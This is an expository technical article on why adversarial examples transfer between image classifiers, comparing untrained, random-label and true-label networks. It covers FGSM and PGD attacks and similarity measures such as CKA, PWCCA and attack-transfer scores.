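# Shared structure in neural networks trained on random labels, and the origins of adversarial transferability

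## Random labels, adversarial examples and the question they raise together

Adversarial transferability is the tendency of a small input change designed to fool one neural network to fool others as well. Researchers know it best from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker alters a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network misclassifies it. A second network that the attacker has never examined often misclassifies the altered photograph too, even if the two networks differ in design, starting weights and training images.

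For an adversarial example to transfer between two networks, the networks must have something in common. This could be the architecture, the images, the process of fitting a network to data, or the labels that the network learns to predict. Experiments with random labels offer a way to separate these possibilities. A network can learn to reproduce labels assigned to the training images at random, which keeps the images and the training procedure the same but makes the labels meaningless. Comparing such networks with untrained ones, and with ones trained on correct labels, should show how much of the agreement between networks comes from training itself. No study seems to have measured transfer in all three conditions side by side, so part of the answer has to be inferred from related measurements.

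### Classifiers, training and gradients

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a classifier as a function from all possible inputs to a set of labels. Its example is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. A network receives each image as a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Papers in this literature also often use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

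A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A layer's representation of an image is the list of activations the image produces there. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. The weights determine these scores, so different weights give a different classifier.

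An untrained network has weights set by a random number generator, so two untrained networks with the same architecture but different random draws have no particular weight in common. Training reduces a loss, L, which is large when the network gives the assigned label a low score. For each small batch of images, gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and training usually takes many. Researchers keep some images out of training to test whether the network generalises, meaning whether it also classifies new images correctly.

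We can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL(f(x), y), which contains one number for every pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. An attack uses this gradient to change the image, much as training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change the network.

### Adversarial examples

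An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the search for one as a maximisation problem. In the usual setting it reads:

max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the network and δ the perturbation, whose size is limited by ε. Most work on images uses the maximum norm, under which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker doesn't need to find the true maximum, since any allowed δ that produces a wrong answer is enough.

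*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the input gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it to the nearest allowed point.

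Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes this small can matter with a calculation for a single weighted sum. If the sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. Noise is therefore a useful baseline for transfer. If a perturbation fools a second network only as often as noise does, it hasn't transferred in any interesting sense. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known picture of the effect. It shows a panda that the network GoogLeNet classifies correctly, next to the same panda after an FGSM step, which GoogLeNet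 confidently classifies as a gibbon.

### The first observations of transfer

The discovery came a year before FGSM. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a slower optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They remarked that one would expect the exact change to be an accident of the particular training run, so they tested the altered images on other networks.

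Two MNIST networks of the same general type each had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. Images altered to fool the larger network made the smaller one err 20.3% of the time, compared with only 6.6% in the other direction. Random noise stronger than either set of perturbations caused no errors in either network, so both figures reflect real transfer, though it was modest and uneven. A heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified between 21% and 25% of the images altered for the deeper networks, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

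Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network with the same layer sizes on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of test images altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of images with noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by about 40% on average, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while its error rate under equally strong noise stayed below 3%. The enlarged perturbations caused a 98% error rate in a third network, which had different layer sizes but was trained on the same half as the first. Among these three networks, sharing training images therefore mattered more for transfer than sharing layer sizes, but perturbations still transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

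The split rules out the idea that transfer depends wholly on two networks memorising the same pictures. But both halves consist of correctly labelled handwritten digits, so the two networks were learning the same task from the same kind of data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the task or the data alone produced the agreement.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network, then tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models misclassified a digit, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

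Later work confirmed transfer on larger networks and showed how much the rate depends on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 ImageNet-style images using one convolutional network, ResNet-50. An iterated form of FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of them, another convolutional network (VGG-16) on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, on 7.5%. Plain one-step FGSM was much weaker against ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but stronger against the other two, at 54.6% and 11.9%. A more recent attack in their comparison reached 84.6% against VGG-16 and 46.3% against the transformer. A transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the two networks, so comparing rates across kinds of training requires keeping the attack and the budget the same.

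### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks after replacing the label of every training image with one drawn at random, so one picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and another "cat". They kept the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule unchanged.

The networks fitted the random labels anyway. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 50,000 randomly labelled training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.20% of more than a million random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right, where guessing gives 0.1%. However,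 one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a small AlexNet, failed to fit the random labels once the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Zhang and colleagues report that random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The loss takes longer to start falling because the labels are initially unrelated to anything the network computes. But each image keeps its label from one epoch to the next, so after several passes the network begins to fit the labels, and it then converges quickly.

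A random-label network is one trained until it fits labels assigned at random, and a true-label network is its ordinary counterpart, trained on the correct labels. Because random labels are independent of the images, nothing a random-label network learns can help it predict the label of a new image. To fit the training labels, though, it must still find something in each image that separates it from images with other labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the network's weights come to reflect the statistics of the images.

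The experiment became famous because it seemed to conflict with classical theory, which explains good performance on new data by the limited flexibility of the model. The networks were flexible enough to fit pure noise, yet they performed well on new data when the labels were real. Researchers disagree about whether this puzzle is specific to neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that is not a neural network, and argues that long-standing theory covers both cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues think an explanatory gap remains. The study of transfer does not require settling this dispute. The more important point for transfer is Zhang and colleagues' brief remark that randomising the labels changes the data but leaves every other property of the learning problem alone,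 which makes the comparison with real labels close to a controlled experiment.

### What the three conditions separate

Researchers can compute any measure of agreement between two networks, such as a transfer rate or a score that compares their representations, for a pair of untrained networks, a pair trained on random labels and a pair trained on true labels.

Any similarity between the two untrained networks can only come from the architecture, the initialization scheme, and the images. If the two networks trained on random labels are more similar than the untrained ones, the extra similarity comes from fitting data, even with meaningless labels. If the two networks trained on true labels are more similar still, the further increase comes from meaningful labels.

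Studies often leave out the middle condition, training on random labels, which greatly limits what they can show. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, gave two networks independent initial weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after each training step. The directions began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had started to improve. Training therefore seems to create agreement early, but without a pair trained on random labels, we can't tell whether this requires correct labels or whether any labels would do. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for patterns of object similarity that recur across 162 vision models and found that untrained networks scored near the minimum on their measure.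 This control shows that the shared patterns require some kind of training, but not whether they require correct labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, do include random weights, random labels and correct labels together, but they compare representations and run no attacks.

Two random-label networks can also stand in two different relations. With a shared labelling, both learn the same random labels, so that if one network has to call a certain frog a truck, the other has to as well. With independent labellings, each network gets a fresh draw. The choice changes what a comparison can show:

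| Pair of networks | Both have fitted the images | Same label for each training image | Labels follow from what the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no | no | no |
| Random-label, independent labellings | yes | no | no |
| Random-label, shared labelling | yes | yes | no |
| True-label | yes | yes | yes |

Each row adds one thing to the row above it. Independent labellings give the cleaner test of what fitting does by itself, because the two networks' labels match only by chance. A shared random labelling is the better comparison for the true-label pair, because the networks in each pair are trained on the same labels. Comparing true labels with independent random ones changes both whether the labels are true and whether the networks share them. The shared design is easy to adopt without much thought. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026), for instance, draws one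 random permutation of the labels per dataset, stores it, and uses it for every run.

When networks share a labelling, the choice of images used to compare them also matters. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on correct CIFAR-10 labels and five on a single random labelling. On the training images, the final outputs agreed almost perfectly within both groups, because every network had learned its assigned labels. On test images, only the networks trained on correct labels still agreed. The random-label networks' agreement on the training images therefore came from their shared labels and is not evidence that they arrive at a common solution.

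Attack success is also hard to measure on new images, because a random-label network is wrong about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 test images before anyone perturbs them. An untrained network should do no better than chance either. A success rate that counts wrong answers would therefore be near 90% without any attack, so it wouldn't show whether an attack worked. It is better to count how often a perturbation changes the network's answer, and to compare this with the effect of noise of equal size. Untrained networks can be attacked in this sense. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measured the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example in networks with random weights, and found that this distance was shorter in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

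Even with all this in place, networks trained on random and true labels differ in more than their labels. Random-label networks train for somewhat longer, and their weights may end up on a different scale. Maennel and colleagues had to account for weight scale before they could attribute any benefit in later learning to random-label training. Unless the experimenter matches the networks on training time and weight scale, either could contribute to a difference in transfer between the two conditions.

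## Four ways in which two networks can be alike

We can compare untrained, random-label and true-label pairs of networks by at least four kinds of agreement. The two networks in a pair can give the same answers, represent images similarly in their hidden layers, change their outputs in response to the same small changes in an image, or be fooled by the same adversarial examples.

These four kinds of likeness often occur together. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision models whose representations are more similar. But any of the four can hold without the others, so measuring one doesn't show whether the others hold.

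### Similar predictions

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of images to which both networks give the same label:

agreement(A, B) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[A(xᵢ) = B(xᵢ)]

Here N is the number of images, and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The outputs can be compared without any preparation because a given output score stands for the same class in both networks, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out.

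Accuracy alone can produce high agreement. If two networks are each right on 95% of the images, their errors together cover at most 10% of the images, so they agree on at least 90%. Two networks that pick evenly and independently among ten classes agree on 10% by chance. The chance rate is higher if both use the same classes more often. For example, if each labels half of all images "frog" and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine classes, they agree about 28% of the time even if their choices are independent. An untrained network need not use the classes evenly, so it's safer to compute the chance rate from how often each network uses each label than to assume 10%.

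The agreement rate also ignores confidence. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% count as agreeing completely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full lists of class probabilities instead. If p and q are the two networks' lists for an image, and m = ½(p + q) is their average, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / m_c)

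The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. Researchers usually average it over many images. Neither measure shows which parts of the image led to the answer.

### Similar representations

Suppose we pass N images through a network and record the activations of the D neurons in one layer. This gives a table R with one row per image and one column per neuron. A second network gives a table R′ for the same images. Comparing the tables entry by entry would be pointless because the neurons of separately trained networks have no shared order.

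A measure therefore has to ignore some differences, such as the order of the neurons. Most measures also ignore overall scale and rotations, which mix the neurons together but preserve every distance and angle between images. Some ignore every invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches a single direction a hundredfold. As the survey by Klabunde and colleagues explains, the argument for ignoring these transformations is that the next layer could undo them with its own weights. But training treats stretched and unstretched representations differently, which is the argument against ignoring them.

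Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the permissive view. It looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons, and another of the second network's, that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the images. After subtracting each neuron's mean, the best achievable correlation is

ρ₁ = max over w, w′ of ⟨Rw, R′w′⟩ / (‖Rw‖ · ‖R′w′‖)

CCA then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, whose correlations are ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. The simplest score is the average of all the correlations.

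Morcos and colleagues found that this average can underestimate similarity. They compared a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end, and many of the correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had settled. They interpreted the unstable directions as noise that the network doesn't need. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Let hᵢ be the list of values that the first network's i-th weighted sum takes across the images, rescaled to length 1, and let zⱼ be the corresponding list for its neuron j. Then

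α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

αᵢ = α̃ᵢ / Σₖ α̃ₖ

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

Papers often report PWCCA as a distance, 1 − PWCCA. Swapping the two networks can change the result because the weights come from only one of them.

The correlations ρᵢ ignore any invertible linear transformation of either layer, but the weights are more sensitive. Rotating the first layer changes them, while reordering its neurons, flipping their signs or rescaling the whole layer does not. (The survey lists PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order, but the sum over j comes out the same in any order.)

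CCA breaks down when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images. With so many columns to combine, a weighted sum can reproduce almost any pattern across the images, so two unrelated layers can appear perfectly correlated. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear form, which most papers use, is

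CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²_F / (‖RᵀR‖_F · ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F)

where each column again has its mean subtracted and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of R′ᵀR is proportional to the covariance between one neuron in the first network and one in the second.

The formula is easier to understand as a comparison of two tables. Within each network, the dot product of two images' rows measures how similar the images are. Computing it for every pair gives an N × N table for each network, K = RRᵀ and K′ = R′R′ᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine between these tables, treated as lists of numbers, so it equals 1 if they are proportional. Rotating a representation leaves every dot product unchanged, so CKA ignores rotation. It also ignores neuron order, sign and overall scale, but not stretching in a single direction.

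Even unrelated representations score above zero. If both layers have D neurons and every activation is an independent random number, the score over N images is about D/(D + N). With 512 neurons, that is 0.34 for 1,000 images and 0.05 for 10,000. The survey also mentions a corrected estimator, which matters most when there are fewer images than neurons.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that one can also raise or lower CKA without significantly changing what the network does. A single outlier could raise the score. If one image lies extremely far from all the others in both networks, its entries dominate both tables, and CKA approaches 1 however the other images are arranged.

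A score also applies only to the images used to compute it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) gives the example of two vision models that might represent pictures of raccoons similarly and pictures of sunflowers differently.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) therefore uses several other measures alongside CKA. One is the orthogonal Procrustes distance, min over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖_F, which is the distance that remains between the two tables after the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together. Another takes each image's ten nearest neighbours in each network and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. This measure can reveal local differences that a global score hides.

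### Similar feature sensitivities

Feature sensitivity is how strongly a network's output responds to a particular pattern in the image x. If the pattern is a vector v with one number per pixel value, and f is the network's score for some class, then the sensitivity for small changes is the dot product v · ∇ₓf(x). Adding the pattern raises the score if this product is positive and lowers it if the product is negative.

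The input gradient contains this information for every possible pattern at once. We can therefore compare two networks on an image by taking the cosine of the angle θ between their gradients:

cos θ = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)

The entries of both gradients correspond to the same pixels in the same order, so the gradients can be compared without matching up neurons. Their cosine does not depend on their lengths, so it does not reflect how sensitive each network is overall. It does depend on sign, ranging from 1 for gradients that point the same way to −1 for gradients that point in opposite directions.

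Images have so many pixels that two unrelated gradients are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rescale both gradients to length 1 and choose the first axis to lie along one of them, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that gradient's d coordinates add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, which gives 0.018, or an angle of about 89 degrees. Roughly 95% of random pairs fall between 88 and 92 degrees. An angle of 84 degrees has a cosine of 0.1, which is more than five times the typical chance value.

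This calculation assumes that every direction in pixel space is equally likely, which is probably not true of real gradients. Suppose two networks respond only to the same 100 independent patterns, but with unrelated strengths and signs. Their gradients then vary in 100 dimensions instead of 3,072, and the typical cosine is 1/√100 = 0.1. So an angle of 84 degrees could mean that the networks use the same patterns, but that each pattern's effect on one network's output is unrelated to its effect on the other's.

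That possibility is especially relevant to random-label networks with independent labellings, where the same pattern might count towards "truck" in one network and against it in the other. Averaging the signed cosine over many images and many pairs of networks cancels out unrelated signs but preserves real alignment. However, a signed average near zero doesn't show whether the networks share patterns. The absolute value of the cosine keeps some of the evidence for shared patterns, but its chance level is above zero, averaging about 0.014 for random directions on CIFAR-10.

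In practice, input gradients are also noisy, so a stable comparison needs some smoothing first, as Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*.

### Shared adversarial vulnerability

The transfer rate from network A to network B is the share of adversarial examples made on A that B also gets wrong. To avoid counting errors that B would have made anyway, researchers often restrict the test to the set X of images that both networks classify correctly:

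transfer(A→B) = (1/|X|) · Σ over x in X of 1[B(x_A) ≠ y]

Here x_A is the version of x altered to fool A, and y is the correct label. The rate does not depend on which wrong label B outputs, and B's hidden layers and gradients affect it only through B's output. Examples made on A may fool B more often than examples made on B fool A, so the rate can differ by direction.

Untrained and random-label networks are right about new images only by chance, so for them we can count changes of answer instead and subtract the changes that noise causes:

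net transfer(A→B) = (1/N) · Σᵢ { 1[B(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)] − 1[B(xᵢ + ηᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)] }

where δᵢ is the perturbation made on A and ηᵢ is random noise of the same size. This version needs no correct labels, so it means the same thing for untrained, random-label and true-label networks.

Hwang and colleagues turned transfer into a similarity score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT). They average the transfer rates in the two directions, express the result as a percentage and take its logarithm:

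SAT(A, B) = log max{ ε_s, 100 · ½ [transfer(A→B) + transfer(B→A)] }

The small constant ε_s only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The score reaches its maximum, log 100, when every adversarial example fools both networks. The logarithm spreads out differences between low rates and compresses those between high ones, so an average transfer rate of 10% gives half the maximum score. Averaging also hides asymmetry like the one Szegedy and colleagues found between their two MNIST networks.

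Hwang and colleagues applied SAT to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. Using 5,000 images, they attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Grouped by SAT score, the networks formed ten clusters that broadly followed their design, even though earlier studies had found that modern classifiers of this kind make quite similar predictions.

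The type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, contributed most to the differences. But the design of the first layer mattered about as much as the choice of other basic components, such as normalisation layers and activation functions. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T, and both begin by cutting the image into 4 × 4 patches. So networks with similar accuracy can have quite different weaknesses, and some of the difference comes from choices that have nothing to do with labels.

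Wang and colleagues' results showed that transfer rates can change a lot with the attack. But SAT scores computed with PGD correlated highly with scores from several other attacks, including some designed to transfer. The ranking of network pairs may therefore be more stable than the rates.

### How the measures come apart

Some very simple networks show that none of these four kinds of similarity guarantees another.

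Suppose each image in a set has two pixels, which are always equally bright. Network A classifies an image as "bright" if the left pixel exceeds a threshold, and network B applies the same threshold to the right pixel. The networks agree on every image in the set, and their internal values are identical too. But A's gradient involves only the left pixel and B's only the right one, so the gradients are perpendicular. An attack on A changes only the left pixel, so it does not change B's answer.

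The ReLU nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero. If we copy a ReLU network, multiply the weights and bias going into one hidden neuron by 100, and divide the weights leaving it by 100, the copy computes exactly the same function. Its predictions, input gradients and adversarial examples are therefore the same. But if the original layer has 512 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the linear CKA between the original and the copy is only about 0.05, because the enlarged neuron dominates the copy's table. PWCCA still gives a perfect score, because every canonical correlation is 1.

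We can also copy a cat-or-dog classifier and swap its two output names. The copy disagrees with the original on every image, but their hidden layers are identical, and any perturbation that changes one network's answer also changes the other's. The gradients of the "cat" score minus the "dog" score point in opposite directions in the two networks, while the gradients of each network's loss on its own current answer are the same.

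Finally, two networks can compute the same weighted sum of the pixels but apply different thresholds to it. Their gradients always point the same way, but an attack that moves an image just past the lower threshold may leave it short of the higher one, so only one network changes its answer.

| Pair of networks | Agreement rate | Linear CKA | Signed gradient cosine | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
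| Each reads one of two matching pixels | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| One hidden neuron rescaled, next layer compensates | 1 | about 0.05 | 1 | complete |
| Output names swapped | 0 | 1 | −1 or 1, depending on the output | complete |
| Same weighted sum, different thresholds | below 1 | 1 | 1 | incomplete |

Real networks can also be alike in one way but not another. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels agreed on their training images, but their later hidden layers remained quite different. Conversely, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found that as ImageNet networks become more robust, their representations grow more similar while their predictions agree less often.

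Gradients and transfer can also separate in the other direction, with successful transfer despite gradients that are almost perpendicular. Suppose we move an image a distance ε along A's gradient. If B's loss is roughly a straight line over that distance, it rises by about

ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

Moving the same distance along B's own gradient would raise it by ε · ‖g_B‖. With a cosine of 0.1, a perturbation made on A has a tenth of the effect on B of a direct attack of the same size, so it can still fool B if it is ten times as large as the smallest direct attack that works. Random noise, with a typical cosine of 0.018, would have to be about 55 times as large. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the perturbation and how close B is to changing its answer, as well as on the angle. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer rise sharply when they enlarged their perturbations.

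### Features that occur together

The example with two matching pixels is artificial, but photographs contain many features that nearly always appear together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary neurons, one that detects cat ears and one in another network that detects cat tails. Ears and tails usually appear in the same pictures, so the two neurons are active on nearly the same images, and CKA rates them as similar although they respond to different things.

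More photographs of the same kind won't solve this, because ears and tails will keep appearing together. What we need are images that contain the features one network uses without the others that normally accompany them. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, produce such images by inversion:

1. Choose a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image with a different label, such as a toucan.
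2. Record network A's representation of the target in the layer just before its final classification layer.
3. Adjust the seed's pixels by gradient descent so that A's representation of it approaches the recorded one. The quantity to minimise is ‖Rep_A(x̃) − Rep_A(t)‖₂, where t is the target and x̃ is the altered seed. Jones's code runs 2,000 steps and divides this distance by ‖Rep_A(t)‖₂.
4. Repeat with many pairs to build a collection of inverted images.
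5. Pass the collection through A and B, and compute the CKA between their representations.

If A relies on tails, this process adds a tail to the toucan. It doesn't add ears, because ears would not bring A's representation closer to the target. B relies on ears, so the two networks now respond differently. The search has to start from an image of another class and stay near it, because many images would produce the right representation in A, including the original cat. If the search ended at the cat, the image would still have ears. For random-label networks, it would make sense to choose seeds and targets that differ in their true class, since the objects in the pictures determine which features occur together.

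Jones compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The CKA between pairs of networks averaged 0.67 on ordinary validation images but was far lower on inverted images. Much of the apparent similarity on ordinary images therefore seems to come from features that occur together in those images, rather than from the networks using the same features.

The cat-tailed toucan is an idealisation, however. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich show inverted images from ordinary networks that look almost exactly like the seed. The search usually adds something closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a visible tail, so a person still sees the toucan while A represents it as a cat. A low score on inverted images then means that the perturbation doesn't have the same effect inside B. The method is therefore partly a test of transfer at a hidden layer, and its results aren't only evidence about which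 recognisable parts of an animal each network uses.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently arrived at essentially the same measure, as Jones acknowledges. They call theirs Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR). For a set of images X, they find altered images X′ that A represents almost identically, usually starting from random pixels instead of a photograph. They then check whether B also represents X and X′ alike:

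STIR(B | A) = CKA(B(X), B(X′)), averaged over several choices of X′

The two calculations differ slightly. Jones compares A with B on the inverted images, while STIR compares B's representations of the original and inverted images. Nanda and colleagues alter the images because ordinary CKA only compares networks' responses to a fixed set of inputs, and finding out which changes don't affect a network requires making changes. Their measure is also asymmetric. A network that gives every image the same representation is unaffected by any change that doesn't affect another network, but the other network may be sensitive to changes that the first is not.

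The difference can be large even between two networks with the same architecture and training data. Nanda and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Their CKA was 0.967, which normally suggests nearly interchangeable representations, but their STIR was 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. On the inverted images, the two networks gave the same label 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other. Networks trained on adversarial examples scored much higher on STIR.

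The score also depends on how X′ is chosen. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that A represented like the originals but B represented as differently as possible, the scores for the two ordinary networks fell to 0.085 and 0.064. Such images exist even for networks that largely agree on images chosen less carefully, so this worst-case score is a much stricter test.

Inversion accounts for features that occur together, but it doesn't separate the effects of training from those of architecture. Jones gives scores only for trained networks, so we don't know how close untrained networks with the same nine architectures would come to 0.67 on the same photographs.

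## What untrained networks already share

Similarity between two untrained networks can't come from training, so it is the baseline that trained pairs must exceed. This baseline depends heavily on what we compare. Untrained networks represent images in fairly similar ways, and each is easy to fool, but a perturbation that fools one should have almost no effect on another.

### Why a random network is easy to fool

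The simplest untrained classifier is a single weighted sum of the pixel values, f(x) = w · x, with random weights w. It has two classes, one for positive outputs and one for negative. Its input gradient is w at every image. The shortest step that brings the output to zero runs straight along w and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Dividing by the length of the image gives the relative size of the step:

|f(x)| / (‖w‖ · ‖x‖) = |cos θ|

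where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. Since w points in a random direction, this cosine has a typical size of 1/√d for an image with d pixel values, for the same reason that two unrelated gradients are nearly perpendicular. The gradient norm times the input norm is therefore far larger than the output, and a small step is enough to flip the sign.

Suppose we rescale a CIFAR-10 image so that its 3,072 pixel values have a typical size of 1. The image then has length √3,072, or about 55.4. If the weights have a typical size of 1/55.4, the weight vector w has length 1 and the output is typically about 1 in size, while the gradient norm times the input norm is 55.4. If the output is 1, a step of length 1 against w, which is 1.8% of the image's length, brings it to zero, and any longer step flips its sign. An attacker who must move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down,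 would need to move each by about 0.023, because the absolute values of the weights add up to about 44. If the direction of each change were random, changes of that size would typically shift the output by only 0.023.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown how tiny pixel changes add up in a weighted sum. Random weights keep the output small compared with the change this can cause. The effect grows with resolution. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a step of only about 0.26% of the image's Euclidean length can change the output by about its typical size.

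The same step works on a real, nonlinear network if the gradient stays roughly constant along the step. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when neurons switch on or off. With one wide hidden layer of random weights, a step of 1.8% of the image's length switches about 0.6% of the neurons, which changes the gradient by roughly a tenth of its length, so the network is close to linear over that distance.

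Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), proved that this also holds for deeper networks. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights and a single output. For any fixed input x other than zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, some step along the gradient flips the sign of the output and leaves it at least as large as before. The length of the step satisfies

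‖step‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ c · √(log(1/δ) / d)

where c depends only on the number of layers. So the relative size of the step again shrinks as 1/√d.

The theorem requires the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. This holds for large networks whenever each layer's width is a polynomial in the width of any other. Earlier proofs were more restrictive. Daniely and Schacham (2020) needed each layer to be much narrower than the one before, and Bubeck and colleagues (2021) covered only two-layer networks. The theorem also requires the depth to stay fixed while the widths grow. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth instead grows as a polynomial in d, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, so an attacker has no change of sign to find. They leave open how the vulnerability fades between these two cases.

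The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give usable numbers for a particular network. Its proof assumes that the narrowest layer has a width of at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) × log(1/δ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. This is far wider than any practical network. However, Bubeck and colleagues had also seen the effect in experiments on deeper networks. So vulnerability doesn't require training, although the CIFAR-10 measurements mentioned earlier suggest that training increases it.

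### Easy to fool, but by different perturbations

This argument applies to one network at a time. A network is vulnerable if some short step changes its answer, but two networks are vulnerable to the same perturbation only if their short steps point in similar directions. The argument doesn't show that they do.

The proof by Bartlett and colleagues implies the opposite. At any fixed image, the gradient of one of their random networks is equally likely to point in any direction in pixel space. The gradients of two networks with independent weights are therefore as unrelated at that image as two random directions, with the typical cosine of 0.018 calculated earlier for CIFAR-10. This result follows mathematically from the random weights and is not a measured transfer rate.

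Using the earlier numbers, suppose networks A and B both output 1, and a step of length 1 along each network's own gradient would bring its output to zero. The step that does this to A typically moves B's output only to about 0.98 or 1.02. Over many images, a step of this length would change B's answer about 0.6% of the time, in cases where B was already close to changing. Random noise of the same length would change it just as often, because the attacker computed the step without any information about B's weights. The net transfer defined earlier is therefore essentially zero.

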